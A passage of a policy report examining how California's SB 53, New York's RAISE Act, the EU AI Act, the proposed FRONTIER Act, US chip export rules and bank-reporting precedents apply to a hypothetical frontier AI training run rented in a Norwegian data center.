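SB 53 covers some models that are never released. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. These assessments cover the use of a model rather than its training, so the first summary to mention the Norwegian model might arrive well after the training run had ended.

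A developer with less revenue doesn't have to send these summaries, but revenue is a poor guide to who can train a large model. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and $100 million in sales could afford the $144 million rental in the earlier example. If it didn't release the model, California might not learn of it unless there was a serious incident.

Even the theft of the model from the Norwegian data center might not qualify as a critical safety incident under SB 53, which includes unauthorized access to a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copied the weights would probably cause neither, at least at first.

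### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but adds a geographic test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, says the act uses the same compute threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers.

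The amended act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. If a developer's staff and offices are all in California and its chips are in Norway, the model it trains has no connection to New York until the developer offers it to customers there. Almost any national release would include New York customers, so the test makes little difference for commercial models.

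Training abroad makes more difference for models used only internally. If ten engineers in Manhattan worked on the training code, the developer would have trouble denying that it had developed the model partly in New York, even if all the chips were in Norway. If New York staff only used the finished model, the model would arguably be operating there. A company that kept both the development work and the model out of the state could avoid the act altogether.

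Wiley describes a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, while California's definition also includes those who have only started. Under Wiley's wording, a company training its first frontier model would not be covered until it had finished, or at least until the run had passed the threshold.

### The EU's two-week notice

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The 50,000 chips in the earlier example would reach that total in a little over two days. Even a cluster of 2,304 chips, the size of ByteDance's in Norway, would reach it in about 50 days at the same speed per chip.

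Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the company responsible for a model must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters most for training abroad. According to Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, developers allocate computing power in advance, so they can know before training is complete that a model will pass the threshold.

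This duty falls on the "provider". The definition, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, covers a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and "places it on the market" under its own name. Including companies that have a model developed closes a gap in the September 2024 proposal. A California company that hired the Norwegian company to train the model, or used its own Irish subsidiary, would still be the provider if it put the model on sale.

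The developer is covered because it sells in the EU, so it has the same duty whether it trains in Norway, which isn't an EU member, or in Texas.

How early a company becomes a provider is open to argument, but the Act is better read as requiring a developer that plans a European release to notify as soon as it knows the model will be large enough. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A model in the middle of training seems to fit that description, so a developer could claim that it had nothing to notify until release. That reading would make the early deadline almost pointless, and Recital 112 counts against it.

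A developer that had not decided whether to sell in Europe would have a stronger argument for waiting. One that intended to keep the model inside the company would usually have no duty to notify. The exception is an internal model that is essential to a product or service the company provides to others, which the Act's preamble may treat as being on the market.

The notice must include evidence that the amount of computation meets the threshold, but it does not have to give the data center's address or name the company that runs it. A provider may argue in the notice that its model poses no systemic risk, but it still has to file.

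A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before selling a model there, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The representative keeps copies of the model's documentation, which must cover the computing resources and time used for training. The Commission could also ask the representative where the chips were.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to SCAI's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but a developer starting a run now gets no extra time. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce the duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.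 For a company with €2 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is €60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

### One run under three laws

To show the differences, suppose the earlier 60-day run takes place in 2026. The developer decides on May 20 to train a model in Norway, starts training on September 1, passes 10²⁵ operations on September 3 and 10²⁶ on September 24, and finishes on October 30. It releases the model in the United States and Europe on January 20, 2027.

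If the developer planned a European release from the start, the EU notice was due by June 3, almost three months before training began. Even if the two weeks started only when the model met the threshold, the notice would have been due by September 17, more than a month before training ended. California and New York would have received nothing about the run by then. The developer would publish its transparency reports under both state laws around January 20, nearly three months after training ended.

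| Law | What brings the developer under it | Does training in Norway matter? | Earliest notice of the run | If the model stays inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations | No | None | Large developers send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 1, 2027 | Having trained a model above 10²⁶ operations that is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Only if the model has no other link to New York | None | The act applies if New York staff help build it, and probably if they use it |
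| EU AI Act, in force for new models since August 2, 2025 | Developing a model above 10²⁵ operations and placing it on the EU market | No | Two weeks after the developer knows the model will pass the threshold | The Act usually doesn't apply |

A law that applies when a model is released works well across borders because a company that wants to earn money from the model in California or France must offer it there under its own name. Officials can then require documents as a condition of doing business, without having to find the cluster, get Norway's cooperation or obtain the Norwegian company's records.

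A company can finish training a model months before it releases anything. During that time the weights are in a foreign data center, where someone could steal them, and the company's staff may be using the model to write software or do research. A report published at release would come too late for officials who wanted to ask about security during training.

Like the September 2024 proposal, these laws depend on the developer's honesty, because none of them requires the Norwegian company to report what it rented out.

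A government could learn about the offshore run in advance from only one of these documents, the EU notice. The notice has limited value to Washington because the Commission must keep what it learns confidential. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, and American officials could learn from it that a model exists, but the Commission doesn't have to include where the model was trained.

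### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Commerce could get similar information under a federal law. The main candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill in the next month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

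The bill would bind any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model above 10²⁶ operations, wherever the chips are. Because it doesn't use the term "US person", it avoids the September 2024 proposal's problem with subsidiaries. If a California company's Irish subsidiary trained such a model in Norway for its parent, the subsidiary would probably be operating in foreign commerce and would be a frontier developer itself. The same would probably be true of a French company that trained such a model and had American customers.

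The bill places heavier duties on bigger companies and measures size by both revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The start-up with $100 million in sales, which is too small to have to submit SB 53's quarterly summaries, would count as large once it had spent $1 billion of its $2 billion. The revenue and spending of affiliates also count, but the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is surely a drafting mistake.

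A large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first registering with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. This would apply to development in Norway as well as in California, and the penalty would be $10,000 for each day of noncompliance. But the registration would cover the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, not its training runs or data centers, so it wouldn't show Commerce what the company was training or where.

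Other parts of the bill would give Commerce some chance of finding out. Every three months, large developers would send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers would have 72 hours to report unauthorized access to a model's weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. A developer would therefore have to report a known theft from the Norwegian data center, at least once the model had passed the threshold.

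Every large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a licensed outside evaluator as well, which would report to Commerce at least every six months. The auditor and the evaluator could both see the records and systems they needed, so either might find the Norwegian contract. But they would be judging how the company managed catastrophic risk, which they could do without listing every cluster it rented.

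The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to stop developing a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would apply to a training run in Norway, and it would bind anyone else who knew about it and kept taking part in the work. That might include the Norwegian company, though a US court would struggle to collect the $10 million daily penalty from a company with no American property. The Secretary would also need to know about the run in time, and the bill doesn't require developers to give notice of planned training.

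### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

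According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would have independent evaluators registered with Commerce periodically examine frontier AI companies and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. None of these reported terms depends on where a company trains, so a company that moved a training run to Norway would still seem to be subject to the evaluations. But an evaluator that reports only imminent dangers would have no reason to tell Commerce about an ordinary training run abroad.

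In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), Hashim called Anthropic's draft AI bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates also complained that the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise it. The leaked version would also override some state AI laws.

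### Attempts to override the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would override state laws too, by barring states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would also bar states from enforcing such requirements, which suggests that it covers existing laws despite the word "new". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) strongly supports this reading, since it lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. SB 53's whistleblower protections fall outside the three areas, so they would probably remain.

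The bill would override state law on enactment, because it sets no delay for that provision. But large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal safety frameworks and register, and Commerce would have 180 days to set up the channel for internal-use summaries. For several months, a developer training in Norway might not have to send California a summary of its internal risks and might have nowhere to send a federal one. Congress could fix this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

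An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

In December 2025, President Trump tried to displace state AI laws without Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the government would have to persuade a judge that federal law or the Constitution overrides it. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were regulating AI more.

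The dispute continued at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal move against state AI laws since the previous December. Congress has not passed a law that displaces SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, whose duties are due to begin on January 1.

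## Can chip export licenses make foreign data centers screen their customers?

Since November 19, 2026, export rules have made foreign data centers screen their customers. The Norwegian company in the example must now find out where its customers and their parent companies are headquartered, because it may need a US license to rent more than a few hundred advanced American chips to a Chinese company. The California developer passes this check, and once the Norwegian company knows its customer is American, neither company has to report anything to Commerce about the training run.

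### How American law follows a chip

Export controls apply to products, while the cloud proposal and the AI laws bind companies because of who they are or where they do business. Commerce's Export Administration Regulations cover American goods anywhere in the world, along with many foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. For example, Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but factories in Taiwan make them, and a chip can go from Taiwan to Norway without entering the United States. The regulations still cover that chip under the foreign direct product rule. Morrison Foerster noted that the November 2026 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope for advanced chips.

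As well as shipments out of the United States, the regulations cover "reexports," which take an item from one foreign country to another. They also cover a "transfer (in-country)," which is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within one foreign country. A new user or use can therefore require a license for a chip that has been running in Norway for two years, even if nobody moves it.

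When a transaction needs a license, Commerce can set conditions, such as requiring the buyer to guard the building, keep certain users out or hand over a list of customers. A Norwegian company that broke the conditions could lose its supply of new chips, and Commerce could put it on the Entity List. For a company whose business is renting out AI chips, those penalties are a more serious threat than a fine that a US court would struggle to collect.

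The legal basis for chip export licenses is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce regulate items under US jurisdiction. The act avoids two of the problems with the emergency powers behind the cloud proposal, because Commerce can use it without a declared emergency and without finding a foreign interest in the rental.

But Commerce can attach conditions to a license only if someone needs one. Under the November rule, advanced chips need a license if they are going to any of three groups of countries, which include China, Russia and much of the Middle East, or to five countries that the rule added. Norway is not among them. A Norwegian company with no Chinese parent and no Chinese customers can buy 50,000 American chips without a license, so Commerce has nothing to attach conditions to.

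Chips for the United Arab Emirates, unlike those for Norway, need an export license. Commerce approved chip sales to G42 in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Morgan Lewis, *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects*, 2026). An American developer that rented from G42 would therefore be using chips that came with conditions.

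### The AI Diffusion Rule's authorizations

The most ambitious plan to regulate foreign data centers through licenses never took effect in practice. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, published in January 2025 and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for buyers that accepted conditions. For example, a data center operator that Commerce had vetted once could become a "validated end user" and receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

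The conditions applied across borders. According to the text on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes trade regulations, operators with the widest authorization had to tell BIS 60 days before moving chips from one country to another or building a data center in a country they hadn't mentioned before. An operator headquartered in a favored country could keep no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the favored countries. Chips belonging to its parents and subsidiaries counted toward that share, so it couldn't get around the limit by moving chips to them.

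Norway was one of the favored countries. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a company there could use a simpler exception if it certified that it would not transfer the chips outside those countries, including by renting out remote access. Shipments also required advance notice if they reached 253 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of computing power, or about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Commerce would probably have learned that a 50,000-chip cluster was coming to Norway, but not who would rent it.

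The rule also put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers don't publish the weights. Those controls could have affected where an American developer was allowed to move a model after training it abroad.

Most of the requirements were due to take effect on May 15, 2025. Shortly before then, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. No operator had to comply with the full system, so there is no record of how well the conditions worked.

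The experience of three chip factories in China suggests how much a company can depend on such an authorization. According to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), Commerce decided to end the factories' validated end user status at the end of 2025. The factories belonged to the South Korean companies Samsung and SK hynix, and BIS expected about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. The two companies then received annual licenses, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), so they have to return to Commerce every year. These factories make chips and don't rent them out, but a data center operator that needs new chips every year would depend on Commerce in a similar way.

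### Customer checks in China

In January 2026, Commerce added customer checks to its licensing policy for chips going to China itself. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Commerce previously presumed it would deny licenses to send these chips to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions.

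Several conditions protect American supply. For example, total exports of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory also has to test each shipment.

Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips remotely. If a cloud company in Shanghai wants to buy H200s, the exporter must send BIS a description of the company's know-your-customer procedures. These procedures must keep out military and intelligence users, weapons programs and companies on certain restricted lists. The exporter must also give BIS a list of intended cloud customers that are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

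An American developer that rented some of those chips wouldn't have to be on the list, but one condition might still affect it, because the condition applies regardless of nationality. The exporter must verify that the cloud company and its customers will not transfer model weights trained on the chips "to any end user not previously disclosed on the license" unless BIS authorizes the transfer. Read literally, that covers an American customer's model too. BIS probably had Chinese users in mind, but the wording shows that a license condition can apply to any model trained on a set of chips, no matter who trains it.

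A chip exporter has to find out how its customer screens its own customers, then vouch for the answers. BIS reserved the right to confirm the information by any method it thinks appropriate. It expected only about 100 additional applications a year, few enough for officials to read closely. However, BIS kept its presumption of denial for exports to a Chinese company's data center outside China.

### What the November rule requires

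The November 2026 remote-access rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the data center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. D:5 is the arms-embargo list, which includes China. Export rules have applied the same headquarters test since 2023 to companies that receive the chips themselves, and the new section extends it to companies that only rent them.

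BIS issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule's text calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, because an executive order changed the government's term.

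The export regulations define knowledge about as broadly as the January 2024 proposal did, so a chip seller can't protect itself by never asking a data center who its customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires chip exporters and data centers to investigate their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls them, even through other companies.

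For the Norwegian company, this is close to the identity check that the January 2024 proposal would have required of American providers. It is narrower because it covers only a customer's ties to particular countries. But it reaches further up a chain of companies, because it doesn't stop when no individual holds 25 percent. The Delaware company with a widely held Chinese parent might have passed as American under the cloud proposal, but it counts as Chinese here.

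The license requirement also applies if a data center changes how it uses its chips after delivery. If it buys chips for European customers and later starts renting a significant volume of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes the transfer, such as the data center's owner or operator, needs a license. Morrison Foerster pointed out that this applies even if the company that now has the chips took no part in the original sale. A Norwegian company that bought its chips second-hand from a bankrupt competitor would also need a license to make such a change.

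A Norwegian company also can't avoid the new section by assembling its own servers around American chips. Export rules often exempt foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but the new section has no such exemption.

**Existing customers.** A data center that was already providing a significant volume of computing to Chinese companies has 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS will review each application on its merits, without the presumption of denial that it applies to sending most advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad.

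The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a user. This could matter for ByteDance, which reportedly rented 2,304 B200 chips from Nscale in Norway. Nscale may not need a license to continue if ByteDance uses the chips to choose videos for TikTok, but it probably does if ByteDance uses them to train a large language model. Nscale therefore has to know what its customer is doing as well as who it is, and the same chips can do both kinds of work in the same week.

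The rule took effect without prior public comment. Commerce is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the details.

### How many chips are a significant volume?

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Nvidia's newer B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion, so its TPP is about 36,000. The official method for export license applications, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, is to add up the TPP of every chip.

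| Chips | TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | About 15,832 | 758 |
| Chip at the January 2026 rule's ceiling | Just under 21,000 | 572 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 334 |

ByteDance's reported 2,304 B200s total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. If the assumed speed of the California developer's 50,000 chips is for 16-bit numbers, they total 2 billion TPP, or about 167 times the threshold.

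The threshold is lower than those in the rules on AI training. A cluster at the limit can perform at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, less than 1 percent of the speed that made a cluster reportable under the September 2024 proposal. Running at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the cluster would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Chinese companies will therefore trigger the license requirement with rentals far too small to train a leading model from scratch. BIS may have set the threshold low deliberately, since it also wanted to restrict running advanced models, which takes fewer chips than training them.

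The threshold measures how much computing power a customer can use at once, regardless of how long they use it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for three years stays below it, but one that rents 800 for a weekend would seem to exceed it.

Operators also have to add up the chips at "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they function as one. If the Norwegian company ran three linked sites and rented a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each, the total of 900 would be over the limit. If the sites weren't linked, it might not need a license for any of them.

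The rule is less clear when several Chinese customers share a data center. Its background section refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. But its opening summary refers to "companies", and Morrison Foerster's description could also mean a single total. If three unrelated Chinese customers rented 300 H100s each, the operator would need a license if the chips were counted together, but not if they were counted by customer. The firm advised the industry to consider commenting on the threshold and the counting method, and suggested that operators with several sites consider keeping chips for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

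### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be diverted from these countries.

Chips for a company headquartered in the United States, or for its subsidiary, are exempt from the license requirement if the sender files reports, which Stan described as monthly. An American developer can therefore install its own chips in a Malaysian data center without a license. Commerce will learn that the chips went to Malaysia, but not whether the developer trains a model on them. It would learn less about a shipment to Norway.

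The result changes if a Malaysian company buys the chips and rents them to the developer. The buyer isn't American, so it probably needs a license even if all its customers are American. Export rules generally treat the end user as the party that receives an item and uses it, and a cloud customer doesn't receive the chips. The developer could still argue that it is the real end user, particularly if it has leased the whole cluster. When the Malaysian company applies for a license, Commerce could require it to report on its customers. Commerce couldn't do this if the training run stayed in Norway.

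### Is renting a chip an export?

For most of the cloud industry's history, Commerce held that the export regulations did not apply to providing computing power through a cloud. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS reaffirmed it in 2014. A cloud customer sends in data and gets back results, while the machine stays where it is. A Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one, unless some other restriction applied.

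The November rule regulates the delivery of chips to a data center and later changes in their use, both of which Commerce could already control. This lets Commerce get around the opinion without declaring that renting is an export. Wiley thinks the rule greatly narrows the earlier exception but doesn't fully overturn it. Morrison Foerster said BIS made "contestable" statements about the legal status of older data centers that already served Chinese companies, so some operators may dispute whether their past rentals were lawful.

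This approach leaves out data centers in the United States. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips from an American cloud company in Virginia. Nobody exports the chips, and an in-country transfer has to take place in a foreign country, so the new section appears not to apply. The January 2024 proposal would have covered this rental, but it is dormant. A Norwegian company now has to screen for Chinese customers under a rule that appears not to cover the same rental in Virginia.

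Congress has considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that Commerce could regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled items much as it regulates exports. That would remove the doubt the 2009 opinion created and could bring American data centers under the controls. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, but there is no sign that the Senate has passed it. The bill will expire with this Congress on January 3, 2027. It is meant to control foreign users, so it wouldn't produce reports on the California developer either.

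### What happens to the offshore run

The table shows how the November rule would apply to several rentals. No operator has a Chinese parent, and each customer rents more than the threshold unless the row gives a different number.

| Rental | Does the rule require a license? | What Commerce could learn |
|---|---|---|
| California developer rents from the Norwegian company in Norway | No | Nothing |
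| Chinese company rents 2,304 B200s from the same company | Yes, unless they run a commercial recommender system | The customer's identity and perhaps its plans |
| Chinese company rents 300 B200s from the same company | No, if it is the only such customer | Nothing |
| Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary rents 2,304 B200s in Norway | Yes, with the same exception | The customer's identity and perhaps its plans |
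| California developer rents new chips from a Malaysian company | Yes, because of the destination | Whatever Commerce makes a condition |
| California developer installs its own chips in Malaysia | No, if the sender files reports | Where the chips went |
| Chinese company rents from an American cloud in Virginia | Apparently not | Nothing |

In the first row, the Norwegian company has to ask where the developer is headquartered and who owns or controls it. The developer might be wholly American or have a Chinese investor with a 20 percent stake, which the company should notice. Neither case requires a license as long as the developer's ultimate parent is not headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The company can then rent out all 50,000 chips, and the rule doesn't require it to tell Commerce how many the developer rented or what the developer did with them.

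Still, the rule gives the Norwegian company a general reason to establish who the California developer is, which no US rule discussed here did before November. The company should now have a file on each large customer, listing its headquarters and owners. Collecting that information is the hardest part of a customer identification program, and adding a question about training would take comparatively little work. The law does not limit license conditions to Chinese customers, although Commerce has so far written them mainly to control access by US adversaries.

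### Where the screening can fail

Commerce has the least influence over chips that a data center already has. The regulations still cover them, and a change of use can require a license. But if operators continue old services without a license, the rule's threat is that they will have trouble getting more chips. That should worry a company like Nscale, which had only about 25,000 of its planned 461,000 chips running at the end of August. It would matter much less to an operator that had finished buying and planned to rent out its chips until they wore out.

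The Commerce Department may not know where all the chips are. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had gone to Chinese companies outside China in the year before the May 2026 guidance.

Chips made without American technology are outside the export rules. This exception is narrow, because a chip designed in Europe and made in Taiwan with American equipment can still be covered as a foreign direct product. The chip most likely to fall outside the rules is a Chinese one made with as little American technology as possible. An American developer has little reason to choose such a chip while it can rent better ones, so this is mostly a future problem for offshore training runs.

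A Chinese company that wants to avoid the license requirement has easier options. It can rent through a newly formed company in Singapore whose registered owners are local residents. The rule covers "indirect" access, so the arrangement would still be illegal without a license, but the operator has to discover it. An operator that checked carefully and was deceived may not have had "knowledge" in the legal sense. The Chinese company could also rent 700 H100s from each of five unrelated data centers. That would give it 3,500 chips without exceeding the threshold at any of them, although it would struggle to use them together for a single training run.

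These methods leave traces. A start-up with two employees and a contract for thousands of chips should raise suspicion, and so should payments from an unrelated company in Hong Kong. But the operator has mixed incentives, because suspicious customers also bring in revenue.

Government checks therefore matter, and they require people who can visit data centers and read rental contracts. Powers (2026) writes in *Mind the Gap* that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry. More enforcement could make operators take screening seriously, but reduced contact with Commerce will make it harder for them to get answers about linked data centers or several customers sharing a facility. A small operator may respond by turning away any customer that has a shareholder with a Chinese name. Four days after the November rule took effect, Commerce added seven companies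 from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, according to PolicyRisk.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, shows why officials worried about remote access. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cited reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and said some of the chips may have ended up in China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, described a different suspicion, also unconfirmed, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

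Sending advanced chips from Singapore to China without a license was already illegal, but renting them to Chinese customers from a data center in Singapore was much harder to challenge under the 2009 opinion if the chips had reached Singapore legally. Under the new section, Megaspeed would need a license for rentals above the threshold. The 334 B200s needed to exceed it would cost about $13 million at an assumed $40,000 each, a tiny fraction of the reported deals.

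Sources disagree even about Megaspeed's nationality. CyberScoop calls it Chinese, while Stan calls it Singaporean. Its suppliers would have needed licenses to send it advanced chips if its ultimate parent were headquartered in China, but might not have needed them before November if it were Singaporean. A chip seller, which had every reason to investigate such a large customer, would have had to settle that question before shipping. A Norwegian operator now has to settle it for every large customer that wants to rent.

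## How did bank reporting reach Americans' accounts abroad?

A Norwegian bank that finds out a customer is American has to report the customer's account every year, and the information goes to the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), but a Norwegian data center doesn't have to report its American customers to the US government. Customer checks at American banks once had the same gap as the cloud proposal. The United States first made Americans report their own foreign accounts and, forty years later, pressed foreign banks to report them too. Tens of thousands of foreign institutions now send reports, but the IRS has achieved little with them.

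### The banking model

Commerce borrowed the cloud rule's main requirement, the "customer identification program," from banking, along with its name. Mayer Brown (2024) and Steptoe's *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers* both compared the cloud version to the banks' programs.

Three months before the proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) had also used banking as their model in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the checks to help officials identify whoever was doing the most advanced AI development, at home or abroad. They warned that the scheme would need consistent international standards to stay effective.

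An American bank checks who its customers are. It also reports the interest it pays them to the IRS, which can compare that figure with the customer's tax return, according to *Foreign Asset Reporting* (2019) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. If a Californian moved their savings from Sacramento to Oslo, the American bank would have no more interest to report, and until the 2010s the Norwegian bank had no general duty to report anything to the IRS.

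### Americans report their own accounts

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 provided the first remedy. Under its regulations, Americans must file a Report of Foreign Bank and Financial Accounts (FBAR) every year if their foreign accounts together exceed $10,000. Someone with $6,000 in Oslo and $5,000 in Dublin has to report both. The rule also applies to companies and to Americans who live abroad. The form goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. The penalty for willfully failing to file can be as high as $100,000 (before adjustments for inflation) or half the account balance, whichever is greater.

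Like the September 2024 proposal for AI developers, the FBAR is weak because it relies on people with something to hide to report themselves. The IRS could ask some foreign governments for bank records, but only about a particular taxpayer it already had evidence against, so it rarely did.

Many account owners came forward only when they had reason to think their bank might expose them. In 2008 the government pursued the Swiss bank UBS, after a former employee revealed that its staff were helping Americans evade taxes. A judge let the IRS demand information about customers it couldn't name, and the government wanted details of 52,000. UBS eventually handed over 4,450 names and paid a $780 million fine.

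*Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues, 2018) uses tax records to show how other Americans responded. About 40,000 US residents filed their first FBAR in each year from 2005 to 2008, and about 90,000 did in 2009. First-time filings for accounts in the Cayman Islands rose from about 300 to 4,500.

In the peer-reviewed version, Johannesen, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) estimate that the enforcement campaign led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth roughly $100 billion, which brought in $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion a year in extra tax. But American households held about $1 trillion offshore at the time. Some had already declared their accounts, but many probably still hadn't.

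### Foreign banks report Americans

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010 to get the same information from the banks. A US court would struggle to punish a bank in Oslo, so the law applies pressure through payments that start in the United States. If a foreign bank doesn't participate, an American payer, such as a New York bank passing on bond interest, must withhold 30 percent of certain payments to it.

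*The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2023) describes the four choices this leaves a foreign bank: stop investing in the United States, stop serving Americans, report its American customers, or accept the withholding. The last choice is expensive because the 30 percent is taken from the whole payment, not the bank's profit. If a bank receives $10 million in interest on American bonds and spends $9 million on funding them, it makes $1 million. With 30 percent withheld, it would receive $7 million and lose $2 million.

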